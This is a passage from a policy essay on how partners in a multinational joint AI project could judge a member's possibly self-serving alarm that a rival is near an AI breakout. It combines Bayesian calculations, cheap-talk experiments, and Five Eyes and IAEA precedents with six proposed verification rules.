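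Much of its work would use evidence that others could check. It could track how much electricity Chinese data centres draw from the grid, study how well export controls work and how many chips smugglers get past them, and keep lists of the most important companies and researchers. The government could pay research institutes to do some of this from public sources, so the intelligence services could focus on what only they can find out.

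The case for such a unit is strong, because a project that wrongly thinks it is in a close race may take risks it would otherwise refuse. But separating the unit from the builders would not remove every source of error, as the Army's and Navy's overestimates of Soviet missiles in 1960 suggest.

The proposed division would also have a conflict of interest, because it would estimate the rival's progress, plan the response, and help decide when to begin diplomacy. Elsewhere in the proposal, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the team estimating the project's own risks have no other job, so that its views on policy do not distort its estimates. The same reasoning applies to estimates of a rival, since analysts who had spent a year planning for a Chinese breakout might be too quick to conclude that one was happening.

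The division would plan for crises such as an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. In a joint AI project, the attempt could come from a member that had raised a false alarm to get control. If that member supplied all the division's staff, its partners could hardly count on the division to warn them.

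## How far should partners discount an alarm that serves the member who raises it?

If one member staffs the unit that watches the rival, its partners still have to decide how much weight to give the unit's alarms. They can use the same arithmetic of odds and likelihood ratios as before, but they must quantify their suspicion of that member.

Suppose the partners initially put the chance of breakout at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The member's intelligence service detects a real breakout 80% of the time, and wrongly sees one 5% of the time when there is none. If the member always passes on what its service concludes, an alarm is 16 times as likely when breakout is near as when it is not. An alarm therefore raises the odds to 16 to 19, a probability of 46%. Because breakouts are rare, the alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true, even though nobody has lied. In 1,000 such situations,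 the service would raise 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones.

Now let m be the chance that the member would raise the alarm whatever its service had concluded. The probability of an alarm is then

m + 0.8(1 − m) if breakout is near, and

m + 0.05(1 − m) if it is not.

At m = 0.3, the probability of an alarm is 86% if there is a breakout and 33.5% if there isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 2.6, so the alarm raises the probability of breakout to only 12%.

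| m | Likelihood ratio | Probability of breakout after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 8.3 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% |

The first few percentage points of suspicion account for most of an alarm's lost credibility. An honest member would raise an alarm in only about 9% of situations, but one that wanted the suspension regardless would raise it every time. Partners who put m at 0.1 before hearing an alarm should conclude afterwards that there is a 56% chance the member would have raised it whatever the evidence.

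Better intelligence helps little. If m is 0.3, a service that never made a mistake would raise the partners' estimate from 12% to only 15%. Lowering m to 0.1 would raise the estimate to 23%, even with the same imperfect service. A bond that the member forfeits for a false alarm helps because it lowers m.

### When is the probability high enough to act?

Suppose that wrongly suspending the vetoes does the partners 1 unit of harm, and wrongly keeping them does 4 units because a breakout would be more harmful. If the probability of breakout is p, the expected harm is 4p from refusing the suspension and 1 − p from agreeing to it. These are equal when p is 20%, so the partners should agree only if the probability is higher than that.

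Partners who trusted the member completely would act on its alarm, since 46% is well above 20%. But if m were even slightly above 0.13, they would reject every alarm it raised, including the true ones, even though they believed it was honest nearly seven times in eight.

Partners lose more on average if they set m too high or too low. Suppose the member is honest, but its partners put m at 0.15 and refuse. They lose an average of 0.20 each time the question arises, against 0.09 if they had followed the member's reports. If m is really 0.3 and they trust the member completely, they lose 0.35, against 0.20 if they had refused. With the losses assumed here, too much trust is slightly worse than too much suspicion, adding 0.15 to the average loss rather than 0.11.

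The answer changes a lot with the prior and the losses. The next table gives the largest m at which partners should still act on an alarm, with the loss from wrongly suspending the vetoes fixed at 1.

| Prior | Missing a breakout costs 1 | Missing a breakout costs 4 | Missing a breakout costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Refuse even an honest member | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 5% | Refuse even an honest member | 0.13 | 0.44 |
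| 10% | 0.04 | 0.35 | Act whatever m is |

These inputs are illustrative, and people in a real alliance would dispute every one. Nobody has measured how often an intelligence service detects an AI breakout, because none has happened. The member raising the alarm would also gain if its partners accepted a high prior, a low error rate and a frightening account of what a breakout would do. A partner that feared the suspension might become permanent could reasonably consider it as bad as a breakout. With a prior of 5%, that partner should refuse to suspend even if it knew the member raising the alarm was honest.

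Partners can therefore agree about the evidence and still vote differently. Suppose they all put m at 0.2, so that after the alarm they see a 16% chance of a breakout. A partner close to the rival might think missing a breakout is ten times as bad as a needless suspension, and so should vote for suspension if the chance is above 9%. A partner that thinks it is only twice as bad should vote against suspension if the chance is below 33%, and can do so without thinking that the first partner is gullible or that the member is lying.

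Doubtful partners can also use the calculation to work out how much evidence of their own they need. At m = 0.3, they put the probability that breakout is near at 12%. A finding 1.9 times as likely if breakout is near as if it is not would raise that to 20%, provided the finding did not come from the member. A huge new data centre, which was 1.6 times as likely in the earlier example, would raise it to only 18%.

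### What a motive does and does not prove

A self-serving motive makes an alarm weaker evidence but does not make it false. Even at m = 1, the probability of a breakout stays at the partners' initial 5%. An alarm should lower that estimate only if the member is more likely to raise one when there is no breakout than when there is one. This is conceivable, since a member planning to seize control might prefer to act while the rival is far behind. But partners would need more reason to believe it than the member's desire for a suspension.

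A member that benefits from an alarm has the same motive to raise it whether it is true or false, so partners need to estimate how likely the member is to raise a false one, given what it would lose if caught.

Partners can check that estimate against how often the member raises alarms. With the figures above, a member with m at 0.3 would raise an alarm in 36% of situations, compared with 9% for an honest member. A record of eight separate opportunities and no alarms is therefore 17 times as likely for an honest member as for one with m at 0.3. The check fails if the member has been saving its credibility for a more important request, such as this one.

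### Reports against interest

Suppose the member that wants a suspension tells its partners that breakout is not near. It would say this only if it were reporting honestly, so the report carries the same weight whatever the value of m. The partners' probability of breakout falls from 5% to 1.1%, whether they had put m at 0 or at 0.9.

The same applies in reverse to a member that would lose from a suspension, perhaps because it sells equipment to the rival. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it would play down the threat whatever its service concluded. If it raises an alarm, its partners should give the alarm its full weight and raise their estimate of the threat to 46%. An alarm from the member that wanted control raised it to only 12%, although the two services are equally good. If it reports no threat, its partners should be less reassured than usual and lower their estimate to 2.3% instead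 of 1.1%.

Partners have to be right about what the member wants. A government that seems to be arguing against its own interest may have another interest its partners have overlooked, such as avoiding a request for money. It might also admit that a small threat has receded so that they will believe what it says about a larger one. A report against interest can still be an honest mistake, which is why the exporter's alarm does not raise the partners' estimate above 46%.

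### Discounting the same fault twice

Partners may discount an alarm because the member is biased, then discount it again because the member has a bad record. This is a mistake if they already used the record to judge the bias. Suppose they settle on m = 0.2 after considering both the member's interests and its past exaggerations, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 16 to 3.5. If someone then persuades them to cut the ratio by the same proportion again because of the past exaggerations, it falls to 0.77. The alarm would then lower their estimate from 5% to 3.9%, which means they would be treating the warning as evidence of safety.

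The error is harder to spot when a past failure has two possible explanations. Suppose partners had put m at 0.05, so that an alarm would raise their estimate to 30%, and then remember an old alarm that proved false. If they blame the member's dishonesty, they might raise m to 0.1. If they blame carelessness in its intelligence service, they might leave m alone and raise the service's rate of false alarms from 5% to 10%. With either change, a new alarm raises their estimate to about 23%, and they act. If they make both changes in full, it raises their estimate to only 18.5%, and they refuse. In early 2022, governments that remembered Iraq could have made this mistake by treating that one failure as full proof both that American intelligence was poor and that Washington was dishonest.

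Partners can also discount a report too heavily by counting the same doubt twice. This happens when the member's analysts have already lowered their confidence because they doubt the source, and partners lower it again for that reason. A further discount makes sense when there is a separate reason for it, such as news that the minister presenting the alarm had overruled the analysts.

Partners can also double-count a good record. If they have already lowered m because the member has been honest for years, they should not count that honesty again as a reason to believe the alarm.

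### How people send and judge biased reports in the laboratory

Few ministers would work through this arithmetic, so it matters how people treat biased reports without it. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory, mostly on undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer showed one person, the sender, a number that was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender reported a number to a second person, the receiver, who then chose any whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, while senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a set amount, the bias. Everyone knew the bias, and no two people played each other more than once.

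As the theory predicts, reports became less informative as the bias grew. The correlation between the true number and the report fell from 0.92 at a bias of 0.5 to 0.39 at a bias of 4. But at a bias of 4, the theory predicts that the two would be uncorrelated and that receivers would ignore every report and choose 5. Senders revealed more than they should have if they cared only about their earnings, and receivers relied on the reports more than the theory predicts. The conclusion is the same in the published version (2006).

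The results at a bias of 4 cover 580 reports.

| Number reported | Times sent | Average true number | Receivers' average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Reports against the sender's interest were much more reliable than reports that served it. Senders wanted a high choice. When they reported a 1, the report was true 61% of the time, compared with 28% for a report of 9. A report of 1 was 6.4 times as likely when the number really was 1 as when it was not, while the same likelihood ratio for a report of 9 was 1.6.

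Receivers discounted the high reports, but not by enough. They averaged 65.8 points a round, when ignoring every report and choosing 5 would have earned them 71.6. Cai and Wang also calculated that, in a 31-round session at this bias, a receiver who believed every report would have averaged 58 points and one who discounted each report correctly would have averaged 77. In this game, discounting correctly earned only about five points more than ignoring the reports, while believing them all earned about thirteen fewer.

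The 32 participants in that session differed a great deal. As senders, two usually told the truth, eight usually added their bias to the true number, and ten usually reported 9 whatever they had seen, much like a member that raises an alarm regardless of its evidence. As receivers, three usually believed what they heard and eleven usually ignored it. Nobody seemed to learn much over the 31 rounds, although the computer revealed the true number after each one.

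Later work has found the same pattern. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarises 25 years of such experiments and concludes that senders exaggerate naively, by adding something to the true figure, so receivers can infer more than the theory allows. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Taiwanese participants also revealed more than the theory allows, though they came closer to it in a simpler game with three possible numbers instead of five. Some of the extra honesty may therefore come from confusion, which would be less common among people who send biased reports professionally.

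Receivers can trust too much or too little. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, cite experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too strongly. *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission* models senders who may be honest and receivers who may be naive, and finds that reports are inflated but detailed and that decisions are biased on average. A few credulous governments could likewise tilt an alliance's response towards what the member raising the alarm wanted.

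#### Empty threats

*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) studied costless threats in a game modelled on international disputes. A defender faced eight challengers in turn, and each challenger decided whether to provoke it. A third of defenders profited from fighting back, and the rest did better by giving in. In one part of the experiment, defenders could privately tell each challenger that they would fight. The threat should have made no difference, because every defender had the same reason to send it.

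Among first challengers, 83% went ahead when defenders could not send messages, but only 38% did after a threat. Players always played the version without messages first, so experience may explain some of the drop. Threats lost most of their effect after the second challenger, once players could see what the defender had done. A veto suspension resembles the first round of this game, because partners would have no earlier suspension to judge it by.

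Some players even heeded threats from defenders who had already backed down, although backing down was almost certain proof that a defender preferred to give in. Challengers went ahead against such defenders 95% of the time without messages and 85% of the time after a threat. They had some reason to heed the threats, since those defenders fought 17% of the time when they could send threats and less than 3% of the time when they could not. People who have made a threat seem to feel some obligation to carry it out. A government that has raised an alarm might likewise feel bound to stand by it.

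#### Silence

When receivers can check the evidence they are shown, their mistake is in how they interpret what is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected less scepticism withheld more.

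In the earlier example, a member has proof of the rival's exact progress. If partners took that member's silence to mean nothing and responded to it with a six-month suspension, the member would hide every finding that justified a shorter one. The hidden findings would justify three months on average, so the partners' response to silence would be twice as long as it should be.

### Would intelligence services behave like students?

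The share of students who told the truth in Cai and Wang's experiment is no guide to m. The students earned between about $10 and $32 on average, depending on the session, and would never meet the people they misled. A government seeking control of an AI project would have far more to gain from lying, and more to lose if its allies found out. It would also be an organisation, so a truthful analyst and an ambitious minister might both shape its report.

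Professionals do not simply lie more than students. *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (Potters and van Winden, 2000) compared students with 30 experienced lobbyists. The sender saw whether a disc was white (a two-in-three chance) or black. The sender always wanted the responder to pick the second of two options, which suited the responder only if the disc was black. The sender paid a small fee to send any message. In theory, senders should always send a message when the disc is black and bluff by sending one a quarter of the time when it is white.

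The professionals behaved more as the theory predicts than the students did, and earned more money. Whether they sent a message also depended more on the colour of the disc, so responders could learn more from their choices. Potters and van Winden think rules of conduct may explain this, since lobbyists' associations tell their members never to cheat or misinform. Intelligence analysts have similar rules on accurate reporting, but their services also deceive foreigners as part of the job, as Britain's did in 1941.

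Experience may not make officials better judges of an alarm either. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* gave intelligence agents, students and other adults 30 choices between risky options, some described as gains and others as losses. The wording swayed the agents more than the students, and the agents were more confident in their decisions. The experiment tested attitudes to risk, not the ability to detect a lie, but partners responding to an alarm face this kind of choice. They might react differently to "an 80% chance of keeping our lead" and "a 20% chance of losing it", even though the odds are the same.

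Tingley and Walter accept that findings from undergraduates may not apply to state leaders, but suspect that leaders vary in skill about as much as students do. If so, some partners would believe a self-serving alarm too readily and others would dismiss it outright. Partners would also get much less practice than the students did. Cai and Wang's receivers did not improve even though they learned the true number after every round, and an alliance might wait years to find out whether a single alarm was true.

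## Which rules help partners test an alarm without exposing its source?

Partners will hear too few alarms to learn from practice, so they need rules for checking one without exposing its source. The Five Eyes have long experience with such rules. Britain and the US signed the UKUSA agreement on communications intelligence in 1946, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years.

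### What the Five Eyes promised one another

The US National Security Agency (NSA) papers titled *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) include a draft revision of October 1956 that required each side to give the other all its raw traffic (the intercepted messages themselves) "continuously, currently, and without request". A partner could therefore compare a conclusion with the original messages without needing to know what to ask for. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British COMINT Agreement* includes almost the same clause from 1946.

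Either side could withhold information about its methods only if it notified the other and described the information well enough to convey its significance. The other side then at least knew that something was missing, but it could not check the description.

The two countries also exchanged staff. Each country's liaison officers could normally enter any part of the other's agencies that produced this intelligence, except parts holding material the other was entitled to withhold. Britain, Australia and New Zealand ran a joint centre in Melbourne with an integrated staff. To slant the intelligence produced there, one country would have had to deceive its partners' staff working in the same building.

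Originator control applied even among these close allies. Britain and the US generally needed each other's consent before passing the other's reports to Canada, Australia or New Zealand. They also needed consent before giving intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially. A joint AI project would need a similar rule, because companies that owned shares in it would want to know how the rival trained its models.

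These terms would not have covered the alarm in the opening scene, because they applied to communications intelligence and that alarm comes from a person. The terms may also have changed. In 2010 the agreement was still the foundation of cooperation, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), but Privacy International had not seen the current text when it published *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance*.

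In practice, American officials often share less than the old text suggests. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) draws on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts, many of whom complained about NOFORN, the marking that bars foreign nationals from seeing a document. Analysts risk punishment for sharing too much and gain little by sharing well, so they often apply the marking by default. One foreign official said that intelligence from their own service was later marked NOFORN. US guidance allows seven working days for a decision on release, but an American official said it could take from a day to a month. Long-term assessments are often marked NOFORN too, and these could easily include an estimate of when a rival will reach breakout.

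Even partners who share very openly can lack independent confirmation of a report. Byman quotes a senior British official who said that readers in London and Washington seldom know which country produced a given piece of signals intelligence. This shows trust, but it also makes circular reporting hard to spot. The Five Eyes countries also divide the world among themselves to save effort, so only one of them may be listening in some regions.

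### Who monitors whom?

Walsh explains why states share intelligence with partners that might cheat. He argues that a stronger state can create a hierarchy in which it helps fund a weaker partner's intelligence service, places its own staff there and punishes dishonesty. The weaker state gives up some independence in return for money, protection and better intelligence.

His clearest example is West Germany. After the war, the US financed an intelligence organisation under Reinhard Gehlen, a former German general. The CIA attached officers to each of its departments, received all its reports and insisted on learning who worked there. This lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955, when the organisation became the BND. The US trusted Britain more and controlled it less, but still posted many Americans at British sites, which gave the US direct access to most of the raw signals.

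Walsh's explanation may not hold generally. In *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, Bock tested it on two cases and found little support. The idea that democracies recognise and trust one another fitted both cases better.

In a joint AI project, the weaker members would need to monitor the strongest, the reverse of what the CIA did in Germany. The strongest member would have little reason to allow this unless it needed something from the others. Under Forethought's plan, the US would need their signatures to found the project and five of their votes to suspend the veto, so they should ask for monitoring rights at the founding, when they have the most bargaining power.

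A theory by the political scientists Melinda Haas and Keren Yarhi-Milo suggests that they would need those rights. Walsh (2021), in *Article Review 152*, summarises their argument that a state is most likely to lie to a friend that has useful capabilities and shares its aims but could do little to punish a lie. Partners whose votes the US needed, and whose intelligence came mostly from Washington, would fit that description well. Walsh adds that a state that always discounts a friend's information gives up the benefits of acting together. He suggests that partners post staff to each other's agencies as "eyes and ears" and build shared facilities from which either can withdraw if the other deceives it.

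Dependence makes both remedies harder. Byman cites a 2017 report that the US supplied 90% of the intelligence shared with Australia in the Five Eyes, and a 2016 study that put the American share of South Korea's signals and imagery intelligence on North Korea at 85%. Some South Koreans believe that the US tried to alarm Seoul by falsely saying that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya, when the real supplier was Pakistan. They also believe that the US withheld details about a 1996 landing by North Korean commandos from a submarine to avoid raising tensions. Byman does not establish that either claim is true, but the suspicion helped persuade South Korea to build its own signals intelligence.

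### The strains of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 Britain reportedly stopped giving the US intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said British officials feared the US would use the intelligence to choose targets for military strikes they thought illegal. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use its intelligence for the strikes. A supplier can set such a condition but may be unable to check how a report is used after handing it over, so Britain could rule out misuse only by withholding its intelligence.

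Canada had already faced a threat of its own. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Peter Navarro, an adviser to President Trump, had proposed expelling it from the Five Eyes, which Navarro denied (Just Security, *Early Edition*, 2025). In *Kicking Canada out of Five Eyes and NORAD?*, Lagassé (2025) discusses a New York Times report that the US commerce secretary had told Canada's finance minister that Trump was considering expulsion. Canada remained a member, but a partner that fears losing its main supplier of intelligence may hesitate to dispute that supplier's alarm, even if its own analysts have found a flaw.

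Other critics worry about the intelligence itself. A commentator in the Lowy Institute's *Five Eyes alert* accuses Trump of skewing it to suit his priorities. In *Australia and the upending of US intelligence*, Taylor (2026) notes that the administration dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council in May 2025, after the council contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government controlled a criminal gang. In August it dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had doubted his claim that American bombs had destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. The administration said it was removing politics from intelligence. A commentator in *The War on American Intelligence*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, thought the wider campaign against officials looked more like retaliation for unwelcome analysis.

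The dismissals weaken a safeguard, because analysts who have seen their superiors lose their jobs may be slower to object to a false alarm. The dismissals do not prove that any particular report was false. Taylor recalls that the US, Britain and Australia all promised after the failure in Iraq to keep political preferences out of intelligence judgements. Himes and Castro (2025), two members of the US Congress, quoted the heads of the Dutch services as saying that they sometimes no longer share things with the US and must watch for politicisation.

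Partners also cannot assume that the rest of the American government has checked an alarm. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that intelligence sharing between federal agencies and with Congress has slowed and at times stopped. An agency with evidence against the alarm might not know that another agency is about to raise it.

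#### Can working relationships absorb the shocks?

In *5 Myths About the Five Eyes*, Vucetic and Ben Jaffel (2026) call the partnership brittle but reject the idea that it is breaking apart. They say day-to-day cooperation has continued because people who share workplaces come to trust one another and develop common interests that differ from those of their political leaders. Past disputes give this view some support. Taylor lists Suez, Vietnam, the American invasion of Grenada and the Iraq war among those that strained the arrangement without ending it.

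Such ties would help most if a minister changed what the analysts had written. A Canadian working in an American office might have seen the eighteen-month estimate in the draft, and would notice if it became four months in the alarm. But Byman found that even Five Eyes staff posted to US agencies often work in separate parts of the building, and a small group could prepare an alarm without them. A lie can also pass between friends, as one did between Donovan and Stephenson in 1941. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel themselves expect continued disruption to erode confidence in what the partners exchange.

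### A warning with five countries' signatures

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that AI was about to transform attack and defence. They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The warning, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), includes no test results, sources or probabilities.

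Readers cannot tell how many separate judgements the signatures represent. With the figures used earlier for circular reporting, one warning raises the probability from a prior of 5% to 17%, and five warnings based on separate evidence raise it to 98%. If four of the agencies mainly trusted the fifth, the probability stays close to 17%.

The agencies had little to gain from exaggerating. They asked organisations to install security updates faster, replace old systems and restrict access. These steps are sensible even if the forecast is wrong, so a reader could reasonably follow the advice without believing the date. By contrast, partners who agreed to suspend a veto would be relying on the claim itself when they gave up their vote.

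The warning would also be hard to review, because "months" could mean twenty months and the agencies did not say what event would show that cyber security had changed fundamentally. A member of a joint AI project should have to state a date and a measurable event when it raises an alarm. Allied governments can publish evidence about a released AI model, as the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed a month later.

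### How nuclear inspectors check intelligence from governments

The IAEA receives intelligence from its member states, which often have strong views on the country concerned. Its staff compare this intelligence with their own inspections, commercial satellite images, trade records and information from other states. In 1992 the agency's measurements of North Korean plutonium contradicted the country's declaration. Inspectors therefore already had their own reason for suspicion when the US supplied satellite images of two sites that seemed to hold hidden nuclear waste. The agency showed the images to its governing board in February 1993, and the board demanded access to the sites.

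Inspectors can also catch a forgery without knowing who supplied it. Before the invasion of Iraq, the US gave the IAEA letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence. One letter, dated 2000, had the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March 2003, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The invasion still began 13 days later, because the governments that had already decided on war did not need the agency's approval.

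When the agency cannot prove that a large file is true, it looks for consistency. Its November 2011 report on Iran drew on more than a thousand pages of documents about alleged weapons work and on information from over ten member states. Inspectors judged the information credible overall because the technical content, people and dates agreed across several kinds of source. This method is weaker if some states had the same original source. Originator control also limited Iran's chance to reply, because the agency lacked permission to give Iran copies of many of the documents.

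In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA. States often want to expose a violation but fear revealing how they learned of it. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, they shared more intelligence with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Carnegie and Carson warn that this arrangement also gives well-informed states subtle influence, since they choose what the agency sees.

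A joint AI project could copy the IAEA's checks on documents and its protection of secrets, but not its inspections, because the rival would not let the project's staff into its data centres. The project's assessors would therefore depend more on the member's intelligence than IAEA inspectors usually do.

### Six rules for a joint AI project

No joint AI project has tried any of these rules, so the table gives inferences from the arrangements above. The times are rough guesses for a project that had prepared in advance.

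| Rule | Misrepresentation it hinders | Cost in time and secrecy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed assessment team | Exaggeration, false confidence | Several days; more people learn that a source exists | One member supplies the evidence and dominates the team |
| Supervised viewing of raw material | Fabrication, exaggeration | Two to four days; viewers may work out who the source is | The source is lying, or the member has forged the material |
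| Duty to hand over reassuring evidence | Selective disclosure | About three days; exposes further sources | The member hides the fact that the evidence exists |
| Recorded dissent | False confidence | A few hours; almost no extra exposure | Analysts fear for their jobs, or voters never see the dissent |
| Separate collection by partners | Every kind, including understatement | Years to build, then days to use; no risk to the member's source | Partners lack access or unknowingly use the same source |
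| Review afterwards | Any lie the member expects the review to expose | No delay before the vote; secret records must survive | The member controls the project or destroys the records |

#### Choosing who looks

The team has to be small. Byman quotes the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member of a group generally determines the quality of what its members share. If each partner again had a 5% chance of leaking, showing three of them the evidence would carry a 14% risk of a leak, compared with 34% for all eight.

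The partners should choose the three countries themselves, before any alarm. The member could reject a person as a security risk but would have to accept someone else from the same country. Otherwise it could keep out whoever was most likely to find a flaw. At least one of the three countries should be outside the Five Eyes, and one should stand to lose from a suspension. The other five would then have more reason to trust the team's report. The intelligence unit that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could host such a team if partners supplied much of its staff.

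#### What a viewer could see

In the opening scene, viewers could read the source's original reports in a guarded room, with the source's name and job removed. They could compare the reports with the alarm to see whether "four months" was the source's phrase or a minister's. They could also give the member's officers a few questions for the source, including some whose answers the partners already knew.

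The best evidence that a source has access is often a detail that only a few people know, but that detail would also identify the source. If the member removes every such detail, the viewers can check whether the story is consistent but not whether the source could have known it.

#### Finding what the member left out

The duty to hand over reassuring evidence needs an index, because partners cannot ask for documents they have never heard of. The member would keep a list of its reports on the rival, with a date and a one-line description of each, and give the project a sealed copy every month. When the member raised an alarm, the partners would open the list and choose some reports to read in full.

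Suppose the list has 40 reports and the viewers pick five at random. If ten of the 40 contradict the alarm, the viewers have a 78% chance of finding at least one. If only two do, the chance is 24%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose a generally slanted briefing than to find one decisive document. Viewers who can read the descriptions should do better than chance, but a member that planned the deception months ahead could leave a report off the list if everyone who had worked on it kept quiet.

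#### Getting dissent to the voters

American intelligence estimates already record disagreements between agencies. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The public version left that dissent out. A joint AI project should therefore send any dissent straight to every voting government, in the dissenter's own words. It should also let analysts object without giving their names, although in a small team their colleagues might guess who objected.

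A dissent is most useful when it identifies the evidence behind it. If an analyst expresses doubts without giving evidence, partners may not know how much weight to give them. Readers will also learn to ignore objections if every report routinely includes one.

#### Watching the rival separately

Some allies are already trying to depend less on American collection. Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026) reports that Metreweli, the head of MI6, has been looking for new partnerships. Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a wider trend towards autonomy. Taylor wants Australia to audit where it relies on the US and build capabilities it could use alone, but accepts that Australia has no ready substitute for the most advanced American capabilities.

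Of the six rules, only this one would reliably help against understatement, because the others take effect when a member makes a claim. Partners can benefit without matching the American services, since even a modest finding of their own can change the decision.

#### Protecting the review

A review can judge an alarm fairly only if the member has stated its claim precisely and the project has preserved the evidence as it stood when the alarm was raised. The review's verdict would also settle any bond the member had posted. But a member that controlled the project could block the review. The founding treaty should therefore exempt all six rules from any veto suspension. Otherwise the US could use its simple majority to repeal them the day after the suspension began.

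### Two weeks with an alarm

Suppose the project has adopted all six rules. Its largest member then reports that the rival is four months from breakout and asks for a six-month suspension. As before, the partners initially see a 5% chance that such a report is true and a 30% chance that the member would raise the alarm whatever its intelligence service had concluded. The alarm alone raises the first estimate to 12%.

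The partners' votes depend on how much worse they think it is to miss a breakout than to suspend needlessly. Two think it is ten times as bad, two think four times, and four think twice. They should therefore approve a suspension when the probability of a breakout reaches about 9%, 20% and 33% respectively. If they voted immediately, only the first two would approve, and the member needs five votes.

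On day 1, the member writes down its prediction that within four months the rival will begin using a system that can do most of the rival's AI research without people. It also states its confidence and the last estimate it made before the alarm. The partners open the index. Meanwhile, the project tightens its security and reserves extra computing power, which it can do by simple majority and reverse later.

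From day 2 to day 6, analysts from Britain, Germany and Japan read the source's reports under supervision, and the member's officers put the analysts' questions to the source. Suppose such an examination passes 90% of alarms that rest on genuine intelligence and 25% of those that do not. This alarm passes, which raises the probability of breakout to 25%. Failing would have lowered it to about 3%.

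On days 7 to 9, the viewers pick an intercept from the index that the member had not mentioned, in which a manager in the rival's programme complains that a large delivery of chips is late. The team judges such a complaint half as likely if breakout is near as if it is not, so the probability that breakout is near falls to 14%. The member says it considered the intercept unimportant. That may be true, so the team records the omission for the review and does not call it a lie.

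**Days 10 and 11.** Japan and Germany buy new satellite images, which show a huge data centre in operation. The partners would be 1.6 times as likely to see this if breakout were near as if it were not, so they raise the probability of a near breakout to 21%. One American analyst files a dissent arguing that the missing chips put breakout a year away. The partners have already counted the intercept about those chips, so they do not lower their estimate again.

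**Days 12 to 14.** The team sends its report and the dissent to all nine governments. At 21%, four partners would approve the six-month suspension and four would refuse, so it falls one vote short. One of these partners proposes a single month with the model's weights still locked. Suppose this would do a quarter as much harm as the six-month suspension if the alarm were false, and prevent half as much if it were true. The four most doubtful partners should then approve at 20% instead of 33%, so the proposal passes at 21%.

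The process has taken about two weeks of the four months. If the alarm was true, that delay could matter, and the partners have granted less than the member thought it needed. If it was false, the member has one month of extra power, and reviewers can test its written prediction.

A member could try to avoid the examination by claiming that breakout was only ten days away. The partners could respond with the same one-month suspension and begin the viewing at once, but they would be voting on much weaker evidence. They would also have to decide why a member that had watched the rival for years gave them so little notice.

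The member could also refuse to show anything. Suppose a member with genuine intelligence would refuse one time in three, to protect its source, and a member without it would refuse three times in four. A refusal would then lower the partners' estimate from 12% to 7%, and even the two most worried partners would vote against the suspension. An honest member that refused because its source was too vulnerable would lose that vote.
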